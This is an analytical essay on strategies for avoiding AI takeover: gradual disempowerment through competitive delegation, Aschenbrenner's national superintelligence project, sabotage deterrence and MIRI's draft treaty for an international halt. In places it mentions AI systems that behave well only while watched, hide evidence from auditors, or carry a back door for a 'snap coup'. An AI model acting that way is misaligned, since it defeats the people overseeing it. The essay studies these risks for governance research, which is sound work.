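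In the Production Web scenario, competitive pressure sustains the loss of human control, so fixing or closing one company changes little. Critch proposes both giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says researchers still have to work out what that level is.

He also describes a fast version, in which automated organisations negotiate deals with almost every major company within 150 days. The same mechanism could therefore operate in a fast takeoff, although there might not be enough time to reform institutions.

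### Why institutions have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the question of why economies and governments serve people at all, however imperfectly. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But economies and governments also depend on human work and thought, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence.

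In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy things mainly because they are paid to work. If AI does the work instead, they lose their wages, and their spending has less effect on what companies produce.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gave governments a reason to educate people and extend political rights, and it means that even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. A rentier government needs less from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of its elites. If AI also staffs the police and the army, the government no longer has to worry that they will refuse orders.

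Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea may no longer depend on living people to persist.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy in one of these systems can weaken another, so the systems can't be relied on to correct each other. For instance, a government could prevent poverty by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising for more automation.

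The early stages of losing control might be pleasant, because people get richer even as their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the later stage, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them, and they may eventually die out.

### When every AI obeys its owner

Aligning each AI with its owner may not prevent any of this. The argument goes roughly as follows:

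1. A company lets its AI make decisions because human review is slow and expensive.
2. The AI does what the company wants, so the company has no reason to take the decisions back.
3. The company gains customers and investment, and its rivals have to copy it or shrink.
4. As AI replaces workers, strikes and consumer choices lose their force, and governments depend more on taxing AI.
5. Companies use their profits to oppose limits on automation, and governments hesitate to impose limits that rival countries don't have.
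6. An owner who wants to go back would lose out by doing so alone.

No AI disobeys anyone in this scenario. Humans can lose control even if no company changes its policy, because companies that don't keep people in charge can outgrow those that do. Suppose companies that keep people in charge grow by 2% a year and the others grow by 10%. If the others start with a tenth of the economy, they will have half after about 29 years. A tax that cut their growth rate to 4% would delay that point until about year 113, but their share would keep rising unless the gap in growth rates closed completely.

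### Would obedient AI warn people?

Critics of the argument point out that an aligned AI would also give good advice. An owner could ask where delegating to AI was leading, learn that it would leave them powerless, and change their plans. Self-interest might be enough to prevent this outcome, without coordination. People could also have AI systems invest for them to keep their share of a growing economy.

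Defenders reply that advice doesn't remove the race. If avoiding it requires an agreement that is hard to reach, owners may keep racing even though they understand the danger. Defenders also expect most powerful AI to belong to institutions, whose interests can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. A government's AI might refuse to help a citizen, or even a minister, reform the government drastically. One defender compared such leaders to the British king, who has no say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. A critic answered that kings lost their power largely through revolutions and the fear of more, which sounds more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual one.

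In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that states may care less about citizens whose labour has no economic value, and that power could end up with a few capital owners, executives and officials. But he finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power too unless their AI is misaligned. Such a concentration of power would be terrible for most people, but it wouldn't be an AI takeover because the people at the top would still be making the decisions.

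Davidson's objection seems right against the most ambitious claim, that everyone loses control while every AI does as its owner wishes, but it weakens the case for reform less. A law that keeps officials answerable to citizens is useful whether AI systems or a handful of people would otherwise take over. The objection also assumes that alignment succeeds, which it does not in Christiano's story of proxy failure. If leaders' AI systems are subtly optimising for reported results, the systems' advice may be worst where leaders most need it.

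Other critics doubt that competition is so strong. One reader admired Critch's essay but thought that almost all its scenarios assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. In the growth example, anything that narrowed the gap from eight percentage points to two would have the same effect as the tax. Another reader thought that the biggest dangers come from AI systems with their own goals, and that Critch's essay distracts people from them.

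Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts the decline. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, given how often people have fought over new technology. He expects AI to provoke political movements and countermovements, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist, because people react to what they think is coming.

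Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think that states could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and that economic and cultural pressure would weaken people's ability to coordinate. Their argument is more convincing for a late stage than for an early one, when most people still have jobs and votes. Jedlička's point is therefore a reason to think the bad outcome is less likely by default and reform is more feasible, since reform needs a public that objects. However, a public backlash could also put a more repressive government in charge of the same AI.

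### The proposed reforms

Wages would be a poor warning sign of declining human influence, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, they rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure human influence more directly, by tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much it spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts and security forces. These measures are also proxies, so a company could improve its score by having employees approve decisions they haven't read.

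Governments could limit delegation to AI by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, or taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. But a manager who has to approve 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute to review each one. And the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by following only its wording. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

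The Production Web suggests what audits and liability would need in order to work. Auditors need records that people can read, so the law has to require companies to keep them even when faster methods exist. Liability needs a recognised harm and a responsible party. If a court looks only at prices, it will find neither when a company sells cheap goods while removing everyone who could stop it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who worked with Critch on the concept and comments as tkgilbert, points to the structure of the whole market, including monopolies, unions and the risk that companies capture their regulators.

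Kulveit and colleagues propose strengthening democratic oversight through faster, more representative procedures and requirements that AI output for courts and public bodies be understandable to people. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests as quickly as other AI systems operate. Giving voters more power wouldn't fully solve the problem, because voters may get most of their news and opinions from AI.

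Companies could agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of doing so alone. They might need a government's permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and the government would have to make sure the deal didn't just protect their profits. Companies in a national agreement would still face foreign competition. If only some countries hold back, Kulveit and colleagues warn, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least control.

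They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed their paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* but knew of no good solution either. In the risk model *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work comes after AI's release and involves managing how society adopts it and making sure that people can meet their basic needs. Reformers therefore have many partial measures, and how long these must remain effective matters a good deal.

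### Resilience if AI spreads slowly

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to take decades to transform the economy, which would leave plenty of time to respond. Better AI methods don't transform an economy by themselves, because companies first have to build useful products and then reorganise their work around them. Safety concerns slow this down wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a superintelligence that people must either control in advance or lose to, and expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

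They favour a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of harm and recover from them. It includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and better defences against attacks. They oppose confining AI to a few trusted organisations, since a failure at one of them could then affect everyone. They would rather encourage competition and the release of open models, though they acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong.

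Reformers who fear a gradual takeover want many of the same things, but they disagree about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many mistakes to be good business, so companies have a commercial reason to supervise it. In the Production Web, supervision puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Both could be true at different times, because as a system improves, its supervisor prevents fewer mistakes but costs as much as before. If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year and prevents $300,000 of losses, the company will keep the reviewer. If the system becomes ten times as reliable, the reviewer prevents only $30,000 of losses, and the company saves money by removing the reviewer, which leaves no one who could object to the system's decisions.

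Slow diffusion of AI would give institutions more time, but it would not guarantee that companies keep people in charge. Resilience is a sensible policy in either case, except where it relies on spreading the most capable systems widely.

### Can legislation keep up?

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law on audits of AI developers, and the audits start in 2028, about 18 months later. Researchers often measure AI progress by task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. If horizons double every four months, which is roughly the recent pace, then over those 18 months they grow by a factor of

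$$2^{18/4} \approx 23$$

That is the difference between a task that takes one working day and a task that takes four and a half working weeks.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties, including record-keeping and human oversight, on high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. At the same assumed pace, task horizons would grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay from August 2026 to December 2027.

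These figures are less alarming than they look. Horizons come largely from tests on software tasks, and a model that can work 23 times as long doesn't have 23 times the influence over a company or a court. Its influence also depends on how quickly they adopt it. The trend may also slow down. If horizons doubled every seven months, they would grow about sixfold in 18 months. A law can also remain useful as models improve. A duty to admit auditors applies just as well to a more capable model, although a fixed list of tests may be out of date before anyone uses it. Legislators can reduce that problem by putting the duty in the law and letting auditors update the tests.

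The 18 months also cover only the last part of the delay. Somebody first has to notice the problem, and then a legislature has to act. Reform can succeed if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{legislate}} + t_{\text{enforce}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

where the right-hand side is the time until people can no longer take control back. Five years to notice, two to legislate and one and a half to begin enforcement add up to eight and a half years. That would be soon enough in the 29-year growth example, if losing half the economy were the point of no return. It would be far too slow for Critch's fast version, where the laws would have to exist before the story began.

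### What reform requires

The strategy depends on institutions being able to detect the failure. Warning shots would help, and there is some reason to expect people to respond to them. After 1945, for example, governments didn't go on using nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons, despite the temporary advantage this might have offered. But relative disempowerment may produce few disasters and a booming economy, so somebody would have to look for it deliberately. Deceptive AI would make it harder to find by hiding evidence.

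Reformers also need enough time to legislate, but takeoff can be fast if they finish before it starts. Power has to remain spread widely enough that someone outside the AI companies can enforce the rules. This doesn't require many AI developers, because a dominant developer could still obey a government that was stronger than it and answerable to voters. Regulation could still fail even with many developers if together they controlled the government.

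If one developer did dominate, outside audits would keep much of their value. Auditors would have only one company to inspect, and it couldn't claim that cooperating would let a rival overtake it. They would need access to the AI systems the company uses internally, because a dangerous AI might never be released to the public. The outside reviewers who found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring this year had this kind of access. Audit findings would also matter in a fast takeoff if a regulator could stop the company immediately, but a report published six months later would be useless.

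Whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting would still be useful for the same reason. So would limits on police and military use of AI, which would make it harder for a dominant company, or its AI, to take over the state as well. Liability would be less effective, because a company that expects to become more powerful than the courts has little reason to fear a lawsuit. It could still deter smaller harms while the courts can enforce their rulings.

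If one developer dominated, it would have no serious rival at home, so agreements among companies and rules meant to relieve competitive pressure would lose most of their purpose. The developer might instead cite a foreign rival as a reason not to slow down, and a government that accepted this argument could decide to help it move faster.

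## A national project to reach superintelligence first

A government that wants its country's leading AI developer to move faster could also take charge of the work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects AI to automate AI research, which would turn a small lead into overwhelming power. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, through a government-run project, and to use part of their lead to make the AI safe.

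### A decade of research in a year

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make the same computing power go about 3.2 times as far each year, or 100,000 times as far over ten years. He thinks AI could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, and that there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million of them, compared with the few hundred a leading company had when he wrote. He expects this roughly million-fold increase in research effort to make progress only about ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of improvement into a year.

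The difference between a million and ten is Aschenbrenner's allowance for bottlenecks. The most important bottleneck is the supply of chips for running experiments, which automating researchers doesn't increase. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would use the chips better because they would make fewer mistakes and better judge which experiments are worth running. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to progress at the leading companies, and blamed their lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner answered that most academics had been working on other problems and didn't know the companies' methods.

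Another bottleneck is work that AI can't do. If AI does a share $a$ of the work $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

If AI does 70% of the work a hundred times faster, research goes only 3.3 times as fast. Even at 90%, it goes only 9.2 times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up requires automating almost 91% of the job. Aschenbrenner accepts that the work left unautomated limits the speed-up, and thinks the last tenth might cause a delay of a couple of years. In his more cautious timetable, research goes 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–27, at least three times as fast a year later, and ten times as fast in 2028–29.

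New ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner replies that algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years while the research effort at a leading company grew perhaps 10-fold. If the next 100-fold improvement lets a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, it will have more than enough of them to find another 100-fold improvement. This calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, but the companies were also running their experiments on far more chips by the end of those four years, so it is too rough to show that the acceleration would sustain itself. Aschenbrenner adds that even if it didn't, a million-fold boost in research effort would produce a very large one-time gain.

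### How a lead becomes decisive

*The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because the leading country could find the other's submarines and shoot down its missiles.

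If military technology also advanced ten times faster, a lead of two to three years would produce a gap of 20 to 30 years, which roughly agrees with Aschenbrenner's figures. A four-month lead would amount to only 40 months of military progress, and armies have often coped with being that far behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough if the takeoff is very fast, but he relies on particular weapons that an early superintelligence might invent, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's forces. That is possible, but the Gulf War isn't evidence for it.

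People who favour racing also disagree about how much power the winner would have. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* contrasts Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage with Dario Amodei's more modest "robust military superiority". A country with military superiority might win a war while the loser could still destroy several cities. A government that wanted to stop a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme by force would need a decisive advantage.

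### What a lead is worth

Suppose one project automates its research four months before its rival does, and then works ten times as fast. In those four months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old rate, while the rival makes four months' worth. The rival then automates its research and speeds up too. The gap in capability is now ten times as large, but the rival still reaches each milestone four months after the leader.

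Amadori and colleagues report that adherents of the dominance doctrine expect any gap to grow until nobody can catch up. In this example the gap in capability does grow, but the delay stays at four months. After that the rival will have a superintelligence as well, unless the leader has used the time to stop it. So the leader still has to do something like a pivotal act, with a state's authority behind it.

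The 40 months also assume that the rival can't copy any faster than before. Let $L$ be the original lead in months, $s$ the speed-up in the leader's research, and $k$ the speed-up in copying. If the rival is behind only because copying takes time, the gap, in months of progress at the old rate, is

$$G = \frac{sL}{k}$$

With $s = 10$ and $k = 1$, a four-month lead is worth the full 40 months. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the rival is only about 12 days behind, and the lead is worth four months, as it was at the start. If copying becomes 2.5 times faster, the lead is worth 16 months.

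Theft could close the gap. A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them has the same AI as the leader. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could easily infiltrate American AI companies, and in *Lock Down the Labs* he calls better security possibly the most important thing to get right. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and protect such a project, claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, the United States may have a much smaller lead than its published models suggest.

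### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead gives the project time to work on alignment. He imagines a project pausing for six months in the middle of the takeoff to become more confident that its AI is safe. A project with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so he expects it not to pause at all.

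Slowing down is less drastic than stopping. Suppose the dangerous stretch would take 12 months at full speed, and that progress depends in direct proportion on how much computing power goes into capabilities. Moving a fraction $f$ of that power to alignment research then costs

$$12 \times \frac{f}{1-f}$$

months of lead. A fifth of the computing power costs three months and half of it costs twelve. This probably overstates the price, because research seldom slows down in proportion to its budget.

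The project could use its lead to do a lot of alignment work. If AI speeds up alignment research tenfold too, a six-month delay allows five years of work at the old rate. If alignment is harder to automate and goes only three times as fast, the delay allows 18 months of work. In both cases, AI systems would do most of this work while the project is still trying to establish whether they can be trusted.

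A project can't use the same month both for safety and for pulling ahead. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months might be enough to win but would leave almost no margin for safety. The case for a national project is much weaker if a project with so short a lead puts winning ahead of safety. The strategy works best with a lead of a year or more, but a country that far ahead has less reason to race.

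The project would also have to know how far ahead it is. Suppose its analysts think the lead is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 17 months. The average is eight months, so a six-month delay looks safe, but it would put the rival ahead in two of the three cases. A cautious government would therefore delay for much less time than its lead would allow. Spies could reduce the uncertainty, though a rival that knows it is behind has good reason to look as if it is catching up.

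### Why a government project?

*The Project* explains why Aschenbrenner wouldn't leave superintelligence to companies. A company can't protect itself from a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing its AI a top priority. Commercial rivals also find it hard to slow down together. He doesn't want chief executives to control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever built, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week.

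The project he describes would look more like a defence contract with Boeing than like nationalisation. The leading AI companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power stations. He expects some version of this by 2027 or 2028, and says he is mainly predicting it, whether or not it turns out well. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about AI's abilities and military importance plausible but disputes that they lead to a government takeover. A government could, for instance, restrict exports and buy what it needs while private companies kept developing the technology.

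On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the Commission defined as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. According to The Washington Times (2024), the aim was to surpass anything China had created. The recommendation did not include Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety work, which is the main reason someone worried about AI takeover might support such a project.

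### Fast takeoff with hopeful alignment

Like Yudkowsky, Aschenbrenner assumes a fast takeoff and a single winner, but his view of alignment is much closer to that of the AI companies. In *Superalignment* he calls his plan muddling through. Developers would use improved versions of current methods to align AI that is somewhat smarter than people. For example, they would check its work with the help of AI assistants and look inside it for signs of lying. Once they trusted that AI, they would have millions of copies of it work out how to align the next generation.

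He doesn't assume that AI will be honest, because he thinks it might learn in training to behave well only while people are watching. He therefore wants several further layers of defence, including computers with no connection to the outside world. He is optimistic that people can solve these problems if they have time. But he is afraid that AI could go from systems people can supervise to systems they can't in less than a year, and that the first serious failure would then be a catastrophe.

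Aschenbrenner also expects a project to do only one or a few big training runs during that year, each combining many improvements that researchers have tested only on a small scale. Each new system could therefore be much more capable than the last one anyone had studied. Iterative alignment relies on small steps between systems, and a race would push developers towards these larger jumps. The lead is supposed to give them time to stop between runs.

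The strategy therefore needs assumptions from both packages. If takeoff were slow, a lead of a few months would give the winner little power over others, so countries would have much less reason to race. If takeoff were fast but alignment very hard, the winner would be the first country to lose control of its AI. A national project makes most sense if alignment is hard enough to need extra time but easy enough to solve before rivals catch up.

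### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs used to justify a race also imply that it is self-defeating. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack first. An AI powerful enough to defeat every other country is also powerful enough to overwhelm the people who built it, and a race leaves them little time to prevent that. If they keep control, a few people will hold more power than a democracy can easily check.

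"The Manhattan Trap" describes the competition to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to a race but fears being the only one to hold back. Aschenbrenner thinks each would try to race ahead in secret even if the other held back.

Which of them is right depends largely on the risk of losing control. Say that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, that winning with an AI it can control is worth 5, and that losing the race or losing control is worth 0. If the winner has a chance $r$ of losing control, racing against a restrained rival is worth

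$$5(1-r)$$

This is more than 4 only if $r$ is below 20%. At 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a treaty would be as fragile as Aschenbrenner expects. At 40%, racing against a restrained rival is worth 3. If both race and each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5. Each country then does better by holding back if it is more than 60% sure that the other will too.

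The numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about alignment also disagree about treaties. Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", and someone with that view will find racing more attractive. But each government acts on its own estimate of $r$, so one that is wrong about alignment may race even though restraint would be better for it.

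Aschenbrenner opposes a treaty because he thinks cheating would be too easy. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, both kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by secretly building a few more. In AI, a few months of secret work might be decisive. That risk is a good reason to want a treaty that would detect violations within weeks, but it doesn't show that such a treaty is impossible. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises him for not properly considering a pause, for being too pessimistic about international cooperation, and for being too optimistic that AGI won't lead to nuclear war.

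He recognizes the danger of war and expects governments to be tempted to disable each other's computing clusters. He wants the United States to offer its rivals a deal once it is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and the rivals would give up their own superintelligence projects. But they would have to trust a country that would soon be strong enough to break its promises safely. A deal made earlier, while both sides can still hurt each other, would need less trust.

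### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the same temptation to attack could keep the peace. If one country makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on its data centres. Every government knows this, so none makes the attempt. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

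*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines what would keep this arrangement stable. Countries have to be able to see each other's projects and to damage them. That is easier while training takes many thousands of advanced chips in large buildings, and would be much harder if powerful AI could be trained with far fewer. Security also has to be in a narrow range, good enough to keep AI away from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. Aschenbrenner wants the labs to be as secure as possible. That would protect the American lead and make the labs harder to sabotage, but a rival that can no longer use covert methods may turn to missiles.

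A fast takeoff makes deterrence less reliable because a rival has less time to act. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice that a project has automated its research and two more to prepare an attack. If the project takes a year to get from automated research to superintelligence, the rival has time to attack, so its threat is credible. If the project takes four months, the rival has to attack earlier, on weaker evidence, and might start a war over an ordinary training run.

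Even successful sabotage only delays a project. The delay would be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or researchers used it for safety work. Barnett and Scher consider an American race for superintelligence unacceptably dangerous. They rate the risk of losing control as lower under mutual threats of sabotage, but the risk of war as high in both scenarios.

### One project or several?

Merging a country's AI projects can give it more time to work on safety before a rival overtakes it. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and twelve months ahead of China. On its own, the company can slow down for two months before it is overtaken, while a merged project could slow down for twelve. But a law that made all the American companies slow down together would have the same effect without a merger, if the government could pass and enforce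 it in time.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought compare a single project with several. They accept that merging would end the race among Western companies, but it could also alarm China and make the international race worse. In their example, merging adds ten months to the time available for slowing down, but only four if China reacts by cutting the American lead from twelve months to six. The effect on security is also uncertain, since a government project could be better protected but would be a more attractive target. They lean towards several projects, mainly because a single one would concentrate so much power.

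Aschenbrenner replies that private companies are the greater danger. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries. He would also require the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials.

This is a strong argument against leaving one private company in charge, but a weaker one against having several projects that can monitor one another. It also relies on safeguards that superintelligence could remove. Aschenbrenner points out that a dictator with superintelligence could have a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force, and so would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising. An American president with the same army wouldn't need to worry about generals refusing illegal orders. Amadori and colleagues mention another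 danger, a "snap coup" by whoever controls the AI, possibly a single engineer who has hidden a back door in it.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct US government control and proposes seven features to make it safer. They include ways to judge how hard alignment is turning out to be, procedures for pausing, and keeping the option to change course. That option is especially important because the leaders of a project set up to win may find it very hard to conclude that they should stop. The project's staff, its budget, and the reputations of the officials who approved it would all depend on the race.

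### US policy in 2026

By early October 2026 the United States had not set up a national project to reach superintelligence. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. This large public programme is meant to speed up science, and the companies building the most capable AI remain separate competitors.

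Those companies also kept control under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Aschenbrenner predicted that the companies would merge more or less voluntarily, but in the accord they agreed only to regulate themselves.

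The Super Intelligence Force is somewhat closer to what he had in mind. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, so a senior security official now has responsibility for superintelligence. To become a national project, the force would need authority over the companies' research and a large budget, and Clayton's appointment doesn't settle whether it will get either.

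Policy towards China differs most from the plan. Aschenbrenner wanted to negotiate once American victory was certain. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported, with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The talks don't limit what either country can build, and Trump said that same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But the two governments have started talking before either has won, when an agreement would need the least trust.

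## An international halt

The talks that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resemble an early step in MIRI's plan for an international halt. MIRI's governance researchers published the plan in November 2025, after MIRI had stopped expecting alignment theory to be ready in time. The plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), includes a full draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. Its aim is similar to that of a pivotal act, in which one project's AI stops the others, but the treaty relies on governments.

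### What the draft would forbid

The main limit is on how much computation can be used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Illegal |
| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on an older model | Illegal |
| New training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
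| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No oversight |

The ban's threshold is slightly below the compute used to train some strong models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and 50 to 100 models were already above the threshold by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

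Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The number 16 fits the training limits. If each chip performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, 16 of them need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

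or two years, to reach the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would get there in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch it continuously.

Inspectors could tell training from ordinary use because training moves much more data between chips. Slow network cables would let a data centre run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors couldn't work out what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards. That looks feasible while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Finding the chips already in circulation would be harder, since smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

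The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or produce better AI chips. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After four more years at that rate, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. Eventually a home computer would be enough, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

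Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To enforce the ban, governments would interview AI researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this practical. But a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI, and if they succeeded, the draft's limits on computation would no longer work.

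If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI might need only a single graphics card, counting chips won't prevent a takeover. This is a weakness for anyone who supports a halt because of the fast package. The draft works best if dangerous AI keeps needing large amounts of computation, which Google DeepMind also assumes in its safety approach.

### Who would run it

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. Each member would have a veto. A technical body would handle the daily work. Countries could ask for an inspection of any suspicious site, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the Council's approval.

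If someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions. They could escalate to cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, airstrikes. All members would agree in advance not to treat such measures as aggression if they were necessary and proportionate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over.

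Scher and colleagues describe six stages as one possible route:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin sharing information.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
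5. Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for problems such as mass unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The new channel for reporting AI incidents would fit the second stage, but neither government has agreed to the limits in the third.

### Why not something cheaper?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They defend the plan with several beliefs that less demanding plans don't rely on.

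Supporters of a halt think nobody can predict how much training makes an AI dangerous, so the limit on training has to be well below any amount likely to be dangerous. They also expect alignment to be hard enough that a five-year pause might be too short. They consider it risky to have AI do the alignment research, because an AI capable of solving the problem may already be too dangerous to trust. They doubt that better defences would be enough, since some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are much easier to use than to defend against.

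They also believe a halt has to be global, because a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and somebody else might catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese one. Their most optimistic assumption is probably that world leaders will cooperate once they understand the danger.

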